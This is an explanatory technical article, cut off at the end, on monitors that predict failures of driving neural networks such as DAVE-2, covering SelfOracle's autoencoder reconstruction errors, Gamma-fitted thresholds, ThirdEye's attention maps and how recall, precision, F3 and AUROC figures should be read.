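# Misbehaviour and uncertainty monitors for neural networks in self-driving cars

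## What a monitor watches for and how it is scored

A self-driving car uses neural networks to turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. A neural network always produces an output, even when the scene is nothing like its training data. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a network trained only on images of highways. On a narrow city street, the network still produces steering angles, and nothing in those angles shows that they are unreliable.

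A monitor, or failure predictor, is a second program that runs alongside the driving network and raises an alarm when it predicts that the network or the car will fail. The alarm has to come early, because half a second before a crash is too late, while a few seconds may be enough for a human to take the wheel or for the car to slow down and stop.

Monitors tend to do well in the papers that introduce them. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, surveyed the field and found conflicting results and no common way of testing. They also cite an earlier comparison in which several methods did badly despite good results in the original papers. Results conflict partly because a monitor tuned on one dataset or simulator may not work on another. Research teams can also define a failure and a timely warning differently, and a monitor's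 score depends on both definitions.

### One network or a chain of modules

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) divides driving systems into two families. A modular system works in stages: perception detects the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a safe route, and control turns the route into commands such as a sequence of steering angles. An end-to-end system replaces these stages with a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands.

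DAVE-2 is the end-to-end network that appears most often in research on monitors. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built it at the chip company NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It takes the image from one front camera and returns one number, the inverse of the turning radius. The radius itself would be infinite on a straight road, whereas its inverse passes smoothly through zero. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The team trained it by behavioural cloning, which means they paired frames of human driving with the steering the human applied and adjusted the network until its steering came close. It learned to detect the road's outline from the steering signal alone, without labelled lane markings or road edges.

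That simplicity makes the network's work harder to check. A modular system produces a list of detected objects that another program can inspect, but DAVE-2 produces no such list. Bojarski and colleagues also note that the part of the network that extracts features cannot be cleanly separated from the part that steers.

Both families are still in use in 2026. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and reports Waymo's view that pure end-to-end driving does not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's own design, which it calls "thinking fast and slow" (Waymo, 2026), mixes the two approaches. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features for quick reactions, a vision-language model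 reasons more slowly about the scene, and the architecture allows safety checks while the car drives.

### Why one bad steering angle is not yet a misbehaviour

Steering errors are harder to identify than classification errors, such as a handwriting network reading a 7 as a 1. As Stocco and Calzana point out, nobody knows the optimal steering angle in a new scene. Even if someone did, it would be hard to say in advance how large a deviation should count as an error. The right angle for a bend also depends on the car's speed.

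Errors can also cancel. At ten frames a second, a car that steers slightly too far left in one frame can correct itself a tenth of a second later. Small errors in the same direction are more dangerous than a single large one, and Bojarski and colleagues faced this problem when they built DAVE-2. A network that learns only from good human driving has no examples of recovery, so the car slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, along with shifted and rotated views, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

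Stocco and Calzana define misbehaviour at the level of the whole car. A network misbehaves in a given scenario if its outputs cause the car to violate its requirements. This definition would include jerky steering or needlessly hard braking, but in their experiments they count only collisions and "out-of-bound episodes", in which the car leaves the road. NVIDIA's team had already judged DAVE-2 in a similar way. In simulation, they counted a failure whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, regardless of how accurate the individual steering angles had been.

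In perception networks too, a wrong output does not always make the car dangerous. If a network mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the car may drive exactly as it would have anyway, but if it misses a pedestrian crossing the road, the result can be catastrophic. Ferreira and colleagues, who give these examples, also cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Recorded frames stay the same whatever the network outputs, so errors cannot accumulate. A monitor that flags wrong outputs on recorded images may therefore still be poor at predicting misbehaviour.

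### Learning from normal driving or from failures

It is difficult to build a monitor by training a classifier to recognise what comes before a failure, because this requires many examples and failures are scarce. Stocco and Calzana could not use the public driving datasets from Udacity, an online school that ran a self-driving challenge, because those datasets contain no crash and no car leaving the road. More fundamentally, a developer who knew which conditions would make the network fail would add them to the training data, leaving only conditions that nobody had anticipated.

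Many monitors therefore learn only from nominal conditions, the ones for which the developers trained the driving network. The monitor computes a score for each moment of driving, such as how unfamiliar the camera image looks. Its designers collect scores from laps without incident and fit a probability distribution to them. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of normal scores lies above it. This gives θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution of the normal scores. On the road, a score above θ sets off the alarm.

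This procedure uses no examples of failure, which is both an advantage and a weakness. The intended false-alarm rate holds only in conditions like those of the normal laps. Rain may raise the scores whether or not the car can cope with it. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. With one decision per second, ε = 0.01 means an average of 36 false alarms in an hour of faultless driving.

Other monitors learn from labelled failures. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe the usual arrangement, in which an auxiliary network trains on the main network's successes and failures, then runs beside it and predicts whether it will succeed or fail. In one of their examples, Hecker and colleagues used camera images to predict whether the current conditions were safe or hazardous for a particular network that set speed and steering.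 This kind of monitor can learn that a busy junction is hard even though it looks ordinary, which a monitor that only measures familiarity cannot. However, it needs examples of failure, and these are specific to the network that produced them, so some of the labels may no longer be true once the developers retrain the driving network.

### Unknown conditions outside, defects inside

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards that arise even when a car works as its engineers built it. For example, the car may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, or its algorithms may handle variations in sensor input poorly. ISO says these factors are relevant to systems that use machine learning. The older ISO 26262 series covers malfunctions, such as hardware failures and software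 faults.

ISO calls the weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstance that exposes it a "triggering condition". It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. The standard covers driving automation from level 1, where the system only assists the driver, to level 5, where it needs no driver.

Grewal and colleagues draw on the SOTIF standard to name two causes of failures such as driving off the road. The first, "external unknown conditions", covers rare or unexpected surroundings that were missing from the training data, such as a new type of road or unfamiliar weather and lighting. The second, "internal uncertain conditions", covers weaknesses in the network that arise because its developers gave it too little data or chose its architecture or training settings badly. These labels are their interpretation of the standard. ISO's own definition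 distinguishes insufficiencies in the specification from insufficiencies in performance.

Their division is still useful because it leads to two different tests: driving a sound network in snow and driving a deliberately damaged network in sunshine. A monitor that compares camera images with the training images has a difference to detect in the first test but not in the second, where the images look as they did in training and the defect is in the network, which the monitor does not check.

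An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. One example in Ferreira and colleagues' survey is a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes that has no category for dogs. The network has to assign the dog's pixels to a wrong category. Snow is OOD in another way, because it changes the appearance of objects but not their categories. Neither case is a misbehaviour by definition. Many OOD inputs do no harm, and a network can also fail on a scene that closely resembles its training data.

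A related distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the scene. If low sun washes out the edge of the road, the image no longer contains the edge, and more training data will not recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned. A network trained only on sunny laps has epistemic uncertainty about snow, which training on snowy laps would reduce. The total uncertainty of a prediction is usually treated as the sum of the two.

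Grewal and colleagues link external unknown conditions to epistemic uncertainty, which makes it the natural quantity for a monitor to estimate. Some early evidence supports this choice. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, Michelmore and colleagues tried several measures of uncertainty on end-to-end networks in a driving simulator and found that a measure of epistemic uncertainty was a promising sign of a coming crash.

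### What the monitor reads

Monitors also differ in where they get their information. Some check the input, usually the camera image, before the driving network processes it. Some use the network's latent features, the numbers it computes between input and output. Others check the output for implausible results, such as an object that appears and disappears from one frame to the next. A monitor can also check the network against a different sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that compares a network's map of the road surface with lidar points.

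A black-box monitor uses only the driving network's inputs and outputs, while a white-box monitor also uses the network's internals. A black-box monitor is easier to add to an existing car because it works with any architecture and requires no change to the network. But even when trained on the same images as the driving network, it may learn different features, so it may score an image as familiar when the driving network fails on it.

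White-box monitors avoid that mismatch, but their designers must choose which layer to read. According to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers and methods work best on different datasets, and researchers have found no firm rule for choosing among them. A monitor may get very little information from outputs alone. DAVE-2 outputs a single number with no confidence score, and classifiers' confidence scores are often too high.

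Some monitors don't fit neatly under one label. Researchers usually describe SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana's monitor, as black-box, but building it requires the images used to train the driving network. Grewal and colleagues think "data-box" would be more accurate. Deep ensembles, which run several copies of a network trained from different random starts and measure how much their answers disagree, are even harder to classify. Ferreira and colleagues list them among the output monitors, while Grewal and colleagues call them white-box. Both classifications are reasonable, because the comparison uses only the copies' answers, but training the copies requires the architecture and the training data.

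### Counting warnings, misses and false alarms

To score a monitor, researchers divide a drive into short windows and check whether the monitor raised an alarm in each one and whether it should have. A detection window is the stretch before a failure in which an alarm counts as a correct warning. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure.

The difficulty of the test depends on the window in which an alarm counts. Stocco and Calzana set aside the last 50 frames before each crash or exit from the road, a little over four seconds, as time for the car or driver to react. The monitor must raise its alarm in the 30 frames before this reaction period, and an alarm during the period doesn't count. They also discard the 60 frames after a failure, while the car gets back on the road. Grewal and colleagues use windows that end much closer to the failure, and report results for one, two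 and three seconds before it. They consider three seconds sufficient at 30 mph, when a car travels about 40 metres in that time. An alarm two seconds before a crash therefore counts as a success for Grewal and colleagues but not for Stocco and Calzana, so the two papers' figures for failures caught are not directly comparable.

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor warned of. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right. Suppose that two monitors face the same test, with 30 failures and 1,000 safe windows (the numbers are invented):

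| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures warned of | 27 | 18 |
| Failures missed | 3 | 12 |
| False alarms | 18 | 2 |
| Recall | 27/30 = 0.90 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 27/45 = 0.60 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| F3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The F1 score, which treats precision and recall alike, cannot separate the two. Grewal and colleagues use F3 instead, on the ground that a missed failure costs far more than a false alarm. With P for precision and R for recall,

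F3 = 10PR / (9P + R).

For monitor A this gives 5.4 / 6.3, or 0.86, and for monitor B 5.4 / 8.7, or 0.62. The formula weights missed failures much more heavily than false alarms, so a monitor that alarmed constantly would score 0.91 on a test with equal numbers of failures and safe windows.

Precision, and therefore F3, also depends on how common failures are in the test. If monitor A is tested on 10,000 safe windows instead of 1,000, it will raise 180 false alarms at the same false-alarm rate. Its recall is still 0.90, but its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.13. Real cars rarely crash, so precision measured on a test with many crashes is a poor guide to how often a driver would be right to trust the alarm.

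AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold or on the proportion of failures among the test cases. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, so a monitor that scores at random would be expected to get 0.5. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.5, and three safe cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but a car needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

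Studies also differ in what they count as a false alarm. Stocco and Calzana count alarms in safe windows during rain, snow and fog, and report the rate on sunny laps separately. An alarm in heavy rain may have been justified, though, even if the car got through. Stocco and Calzana also count a run of consecutive false alarms only once, reasoning that the first would already have started the safe manoeuvre. Grewal and colleagues write that they took false alarms from sunny laps, but also that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, so it is not entirely clear what their precision figures include.

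### The Udacity track and the cars of 2026

Much of this research uses the same driving simulator, which Udacity built on the Unity game engine. A person first drives the car while the simulator records images and steering, and a network trained on the recording then takes over. The simulator came with two tracks. Stocco and Calzana added a third, along with components needed to study failures. One gradually introduces darkness, rain, snow or fog, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. Another detects when the car hits something or leaves the road, and puts it back so that the drive can continue. The car never goes faster than 30 mph.

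Simulated crashes harm no one, so Stocco and Calzana could collect 765 labelled collisions and exits from the road, which would have been irresponsible with real cars.

The driving network is usually DAVE-2 or a close variant. Grewal and colleagues' version has five fully connected layers instead of the original three, and they trained it on about 32,000 images from sunny laps. The network only has to keep the car in its lane. The 2016 original drove on real roads in New Jersey and steered by itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

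Driving models of 2026 are very different from DAVE-2. NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it first writes out a chain of reasoning that connects a driving decision to its causes, and a second component then generates the accelerations and curvatures of a future path. One version has about 11 billion parameters, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), some 44,000 times as many as DAVE-2. NVIDIA says the later Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and takes images from up to seven cameras, and it tests the model's planned paths over 6.4 seconds.

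Alpamayo is too large for some methods that are practical on the much smaller DAVE-2. Grewal and colleagues ran an ensemble of 50 DAVE-2 copies in 1.37 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone of one 11-billion-parameter Alpamayo take up about 22 gigabytes, so 50 copies would need more than a terabyte. But Alpamayo also gives a monitor more output to check. DAVE-2 outputs one number per frame, while Alpamayo outputs a path several seconds long and a written reason for it, and a monitor can compare both with the road ahead.

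## SelfOracle: warning when the camera image looks unfamiliar

SelfOracle learns only from normal driving. It checks how well each new camera image fits the patterns in the driving network's training images and raises an alarm when the fit is poor. Stocco and Calzana presented it at a software engineering conference in 2020.

### Rebuilding the camera image

The core of SelfOracle is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder reduces the image to a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code alone. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt images come close to the originals. The code is too small to hold every pixel, so the network has to learn what the training images have in common, such as where the road and the sky usually are.

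An autoencoder trained on sunny laps therefore rebuilds a new sunny image fairly well. In heavy rain or at night it does worse, because the decoder has only learned to draw sunny scenes. SelfOracle measures the mismatch as the mean squared error over all pixels:

e = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the image's width and height, C is the number of colour channels, x is a pixel value in the camera image, and x′ is the matching value in the reconstruction.

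A figure in the 2019 preprint by Stocco and Calzana shows DAVE-2 driving four laps: sun, light rain, sun again, and heavy rain at night. Three frames have errors of 0.0137, 0.0267 and 0.0588, against a threshold of 0.025. In light rain, the car strays from the centre of the road and the error rises moderately. In heavy rain, the error rises well above the threshold and the car drives off the road.

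### From errors to a threshold

For a chosen false-alarm rate ε, Stocco and Calzana could simply set the threshold at the value that a share ε of the errors on normal images exceeds, but large errors are rare in normal driving. Beyond the largest error in the data, the estimated false-alarm rate would be zero, which is too optimistic. They therefore fit a smooth curve, the Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right:

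f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

The shape α and the rate β determine the curve, which has mean α/β and standard deviation √α/β. Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the α and β that make the observed errors most probable.

For one autoencoder, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392. The average error is then 15/392, or about 0.038, with a standard deviation of about 0.010. The thresholds follow from the inverse of the cumulative distribution:

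| Chosen false-alarm rate ε | Threshold θ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

These thresholds apply only to the autoencoder that produced the errors. The preprint's threshold of 0.025 is below the average error here, so it must come from a different fit.

SelfOracle compares the average error over the last k frames with the threshold, because one odd frame has little effect on where the car goes. Suppose that k is 10 and the error has been steady at 0.038. A single frame with an error of 0.10 raises the average to only 0.044, which is below the 5% setting's threshold of 0.056, so there is no alarm. If the error instead jumps to 0.07 and stays there, the average passes the threshold on the sixth frame, about half a second later. Stocco and Calzana found that varying k between 4 and 15 frames had little effect on their results.

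### Why the Gamma curve is only an approximation

To justify the Gamma distribution, Stocco and Calzana assume that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that can differ between pixels and colour channels. They say that the sum of the squared errors then follows a Gamma distribution.

That is exactly true if the pixel errors are independent and have equal variances. If the variances differ or the errors are correlated, the sum is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which a Gamma curve can approximate but generally doesn't match exactly. Errors in neighbouring pixels are bound to be correlated, because a decoder that draws the edge of the road slightly too far left gets a strip of pixels wrong.

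The fitted shape α roughly indicates how strong these effects are. The driving networks received images of 66 by 200 pixels in three channels, or 39,600 values. If the errors in these values were independent and had equal variance, α would be half the number of values, or 19,800, and the error would vary by less than 1% from frame to frame. The fitted α of 15 corresponds to a variation of about 26%, as if each image had only 30 independent pixel errors. Some of this variation probably arises because some stretches of the track are harder to rebuild than others.

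The curve can still be useful if it produces the intended number of false alarms. The variational autoencoder had the highest recall of the versions at the 5% setting, and its false-alarm rate on normal laps was 4.6% at that setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting. Stocco and Calzana take this as confirmation of the Gamma model. The first rate is close to the intended one, but the second is five times lower than intended. The averaging may explain this, because the curve describes single frames while the alarm depends on averages, which vary less.

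### Seventy-two simulated drives

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three driving networks. DAVE-2 and Epoch steer from the current image, while Chauffeur also uses features from the previous 100 images. All three were trained on normal laps of three tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) and could drive several laps in normal conditions without crashing or leaving the road.

Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions: normal, a day/night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day/night cycle combined with each kind of weather. With three networks and three tracks, that made 72 simulations. The weather varied between its lightest and heaviest levels over 60 seconds, so the car drove through both on different parts of the track.

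The team scored the monitors afterwards on the recorded images. They set aside the 50 frames before each failure as a "reaction period" and discarded the 60 frames after it as a "healing period". A correct warning had to fall within a 30-frame window, which could not overlap with the healing period of an earlier failure. The results cover 526 failures, fewer than the 765 in the published dataset, presumably because some failures followed an earlier one too closely to leave room for a full window.

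### What the headline of 77% means

According to the abstract, SelfOracle "can predict 77% misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance". The 77% is the recall of the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting, where it warned of 405 of the 526 failures. The six seconds come from a separate test in which Stocco and Calzana lengthened the reaction period and tracked the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that covers all possible thresholds. The score fell only slightly when the warning had to come about six seconds ahead. They caution that the small drop may be partly due to the test itself, in which the weather worsened smoothly. In such a test, a monitor that detects rain will warn early of any failure that happens once the rain gets heavy.

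The 2019 preprint also paired the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The abstract and introduction of the published paper omit the 1% figure. In the published results, the autoencoder that caught 77% of the failures had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. When set to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 56%.

For DAVE-2 alone, the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting warned of 149 of 196 failures, a recall of 0.76. It also raised 304 false alarms, for a precision of 0.33. The false-alarm rate was 0.042 on normal laps and 0.134 in changed conditions. Stocco and Calzana expected this increase because light rain or thin fog changes the image without necessarily causing a failure.

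Even 0.134 understates how often the alarm was on, because the count treats consecutive false alarms as one. The size of this effect can be estimated from the published results. Another autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1% setting, so its results give the total number of safe windows in DAVE-2's drives in changed conditions, which was 4,282. The variational autoencoder at the 5% setting raised no alarm in 1,970 of them. If the other 2,312 were all above the threshold, as the counting rule implies, the alarm was on in 54% of the safe windows.

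An alarm in any one window would then have preceded a failure about 6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a randomly chosen window. The AUROC of 0.90 for this set-up also seems to depend on leaving out the repeated alarms, because with a recall of 0.76 at a false-alarm rate of 0.54, the AUROC could be at most 0.87.

Even if there are good reasons to count each run once, a car that switched to fallback at these alarms would have been in fallback for much of the time it was driving safely in bad weather. SelfOracle was good at detecting changed conditions but much weaker at picking out the moments in bad weather when the car was about to fail.

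### Five ways to rebuild an image, and DeepRoad

Stocco and Calzana tried five networks as the image rebuilder. One was the variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer, the deep one has five fully connected layers, and the convolutional one uses the kind of layers common in image recognition. The fifth, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, predicts the current image from the preceding ones, so its error measures how unexpectedly the scene has changed.

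They also compared SelfOracle with an earlier input check from *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). DeepRoad passes each image through VGGNet, an existing image classifier, and extracts features that describe the image's content and texture. It reduces these features to three numbers, which it treats as the coordinates of a point. An image counts as invalid if its point lies too far from those of the training images.

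In their own test, Zhang and colleagues used sunny images from the Udacity dataset and rainy and snowy ones from YouTube. With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected 100% of the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. The rainy and snowy images came from different videos than the training images, so different cameras and roads may explain some of the difference in rejection rates. The test also included no driving failures for the check to predict.

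Zhang and colleagues had not released their code, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version and gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600. These are the results in changed conditions for all three driving networks together, except where the column says otherwise:

| Method | Recall (5% setting) | Precision (5%) | False-alarm rate (5%) | False-alarm rate on normal laps (5%) | Recall (1% setting) |
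|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.119 | 0.046 | 0.56 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.60 |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.00 |
| DeepRoad's check | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.054 | 0.21 |

The simple autoencoder did nearly as well as the variational one at the 5% setting and slightly better at the 1% setting, so a monitor of this kind apparently doesn't need a sophisticated network.

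The LSTM had low recall because its threshold was too high. At the 5% setting, it should have raised false alarms in about 5% of windows on normal laps, but it raised practically none. A lower threshold would have caught more failures. Across all thresholds, the LSTM had the largest area under the precision-recall curve of the six, 0.329 against 0.320 for the variational autoencoder, so it ranked dangerous windows above safe ones at least as well. The fitting procedure can therefore set a poor threshold for a good score, and how well it works with one autoencoder is little guide to how well it will work with another.

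DeepRoad's check caught less than half as many failures as the variational autoencoder, at a similar false-alarm rate. It was also slower, taking about 45 milliseconds per image compared with 3, and its running time grows with the number of training images. Stocco and Calzana acknowledge that their reimplementation of DeepRoad may weaken the comparison. Still, the result shows that the original test was a poor guide to how well the check predicts failures, because the check rejected every rainy YouTube image in that test but caught only a third of the failures in the simulator.

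### The driving network is missing from the score

The main objection to SelfOracle is that its score depends only on the image. Two driving networks that receive the same image get the same score, even if one steers safely and the other is about to leave the road. A network that copes well with unfamiliar scenes therefore gets more false alarms.

The 2020 results already show signs of this problem. Chauffeur had 121 failures in the scored windows, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. Precision at the 5% setting was 0.20 with Chauffeur, 0.33 with DAVE-2 and 0.32 with Epoch. Chauffeur coped better with the changed conditions, but the autoencoder's warnings could not reflect that.

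One response is to take the score from the driving network itself. ThirdEye, by Tonella and co-authors (2022), does this with attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Grewal and colleagues also took this approach, testing measures of the network's own uncertainty. Another response is to keep the autoencoder and correct it with evidence from the driving network.

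### Retraining the monitor on its own false alarms

*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) attributes many of SelfOracle's false alarms to an imbalance in its training images. Some scenes are rare on the normal laps, so the autoencoder reconstructs them badly, although the driving network may handle them well.

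Their solution is to collect such scenes while the car drives. When the autoencoder's error exceeds the threshold, the system checks how the driving is going. It can do this in two ways:

- **Uncertainty of the driving network.** The system runs the network 128 times on the same image with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and measures how much the steering angles vary.
- **Distance from the centre of the road.** The limit is 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track.

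If the driving network is confident, or the car is close enough to the centre, the system treats the alarm as probably false and saves the image for retraining the autoencoder. Nobody has to label these images, because the autoencoder only needs to reproduce them. They would be far less useful for retraining the driving network, which needs a correct steering angle for each one.

Retraining can also do damage. An autoencoder that adapts to new images may get worse at ones it used to rebuild well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella had previously duplicated the false-alarm images and removed some of the others, which caused a good deal of forgetting. In the new method, each image i has a weight wᵢ that grows with its reconstruction error, and training minimises the weighted sum

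L = Σ wᵢ · d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where d is the error between the image and its reconstruction. Badly rebuilt images therefore have more influence, and the training set doesn't grow. This reduced false alarms by as much as or more than duplication in every set-up they tested, usually with less forgetting.

They tested the method with DAVE-2, using sunny laps as normal conditions and rain as the cause of failures. They also varied the size of the code. The original variational autoencoder had reduced each image to just two numbers, which they concluded was too few. The table gives averages over the three tracks for versions trained with the mean squared error, using dropout to identify the false alarms. Recall and precision are for warnings three seconds before a failure:

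| Variational autoencoder | False-alarm frames on sunny laps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 2 numbers, before retraining | 156 | 66% | 60% |
| Code of 16 numbers, before retraining | 154 | 88% | 70% |
| Code of 16 numbers, after weighted retraining | 16 | 95% | 82% |

The larger code produced most of the gain in recall and left the number of false alarms almost unchanged. Retraining then removed about 90% of the false alarms. It also raised recall slightly, which is harder to explain, because retraining on sunny images would not obviously make rain easier to detect.

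These precision figures are much higher than those from 2020, but the tests differed. Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms only on sunny laps, whereas the precision of 0.28 in the earlier study also reflected alarms in rain, snow and fog that were not followed by a failure. Their test also accepted warnings closer to the failure.

The retraining also used only false alarms from sunny laps, although SelfOracle raised most of its false alarms in changed conditions. The experiment doesn't show whether the monitor could learn that a particular driving network copes with light rain. It is also unclear how well dropout distinguishes false alarms from justified ones. On sunny laps, dropout correctly identified 92% of the false alarms, but its threshold was set so that about 95% of normal frames would count as confident anyway. On the Jungle track, dropout missed a few frames in which the car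 was suddenly in danger, while the car's distance from the centre of the road revealed the problem.

Stocco and Tonella point out another risk of letting the driving network influence its own monitor. The network may happen to steer reasonably through a scene that should count as an anomaly. If the system adds that scene to the monitor's training images, the monitor becomes less sensitive to similar scenes, including ones where the network would fail. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, where the retrained monitor still caught most failures, but they consider it an open problem.

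## ThirdEye: warning from the network's attention maps

ThirdEye sets its threshold from normal laps, as SelfOracle does, but takes its score from the driving network. For each camera frame, it computes an attention map, an image whose brightest pixels are the ones that most affect the steering angle. These maps are unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. Two networks given the same frame produce different maps, so one can set off an alarm while the other does not.

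Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) illustrate the idea in *ThirdEye* with two maps. In normal driving, the bright pixels form two clusters that follow the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road in unfamiliar conditions, only part of the brightness is still on the road, and much of the rest is in the background. The team assumes that the network is less reliable when its maps look unusual, and that an anomaly detector trained on normal maps can pick out the unusual ones. ThirdEye is a white-box monitor, but developers can use it without modifying or retraining the driving network.

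### From a steering angle to a map

The steering angle f(x) depends on every pixel of the image x. The simplest attention map records the derivative of the angle with respect to each pixel:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

If the map's value at a pixel is 0.01, brightening that pixel by one unit changes the steering angle by about 0.01 degrees. DAVE-2 suits this calculation because it has only one output. With Alpamayo, a designer would first have to choose one number to differentiate, such as the curvature at one point on the planned path.

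Maps made this way are usually speckled with bright pixels, scattered for no obvious reason. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method that ThirdEye uses, suggests that the speckle arises because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the image. One demonstration follows a short path between two versions of a photo that people can't tell apart. An image classifier labels every version along the path correctly, yet the derivatives at a single pixel change a great deal. Many networks consist of units that either pass their input on or output zero, and the derivative can jump whenever one of these units switches.

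SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) · Σ h(x + noise)

ThirdEye uses 20 noisy copies of each frame, with a noise level of 20%. In tf_keras_vis, the toolkit ThirdEye uses for its maps, this means the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of the image's range. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is 51 units, enough to make the copies visibly grainy. Averaging the 20 maps reduces their random variation by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Because this takes 20 gradient calculations per frame, Grewal and colleagues doubt whether attention maps are practical while a car is driving.

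*SmoothGrad* recommends a noise level of 10% to 20% because maps of ordinary photographs looked clearest in that range, and notes that the best level depends on the image. There is no correct map to compare with, but this matters less for a monitor than for a person who wants an explanation, since a monitor only needs the maps to change before failures. However, the noise level that makes the maps clearest may not give the best warnings.

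A pixel that is dark in the map can also be important. If a lane marking is already so clear that brightening it further makes no difference to the steering, its derivative is close to zero, even though removing the marking would send the car off the road. Because of this effect, called saturation, a fainter map does not necessarily mean that the network is less confident.

### Three scores and their formulas

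ThirdEye reduces each map to one number, and Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. In the formulas below, h_t is the map for frame t, N is the number of values in it, and each sum is over all N values.

The average intensity is

A_t = (1/N) · Σ h_t

The change score is meant to detect a map that keeps shifting as the car drives:

D_t = (1/N) · Σ (h_t − h_{t−1})

The third score is a reconstruction error, computed as in SelfOracle but on the attention map instead of the camera image, with a variational autoencoder trained on normal maps. It is the only one of the three scores that depends on where the bright pixels are. If all the brightness moved from the lane to the sky, the average intensity would stay the same, but an autoencoder trained on maps with bright lanes would probably reconstruct the new map badly.

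The change score has a problem as printed. The differences keep their signs, so the average of the differences is just the difference of the averages:

D_t = A_t − A_{t−1}

An attention map of 100 pixels might have ten lane pixels with the value 1 and the rest at 0. If the ten bright pixels are in the sky in the next frame, the lane contributes −10 to the sum and the sky contributes +10, so the change score is zero even though every bright pixel has moved. With absolute differences, |h_t − h_{t−1}|, the score would be 20/100, or 0.2. Only the absolute version measures what Stocco and colleagues say they intend to.

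The choice of threshold raises the same doubt. Stocco and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal laps because, they say, all the scores are positive. Signed changes would be negative about half the time, since average intensity cannot keep rising for a whole lap. The method could hide this, because ThirdEye groups frames into windows and compares the maximum or mean score of each window with the threshold. The maximum of a second's worth of signed changes would nearly always be positive, though the mean would often be negative. They printed the same signed formula on their conference slides, so it is probably not a typing error. Anyone reusing the score would need to check which version the released program computes.

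### An alarm that goes off when attention rises

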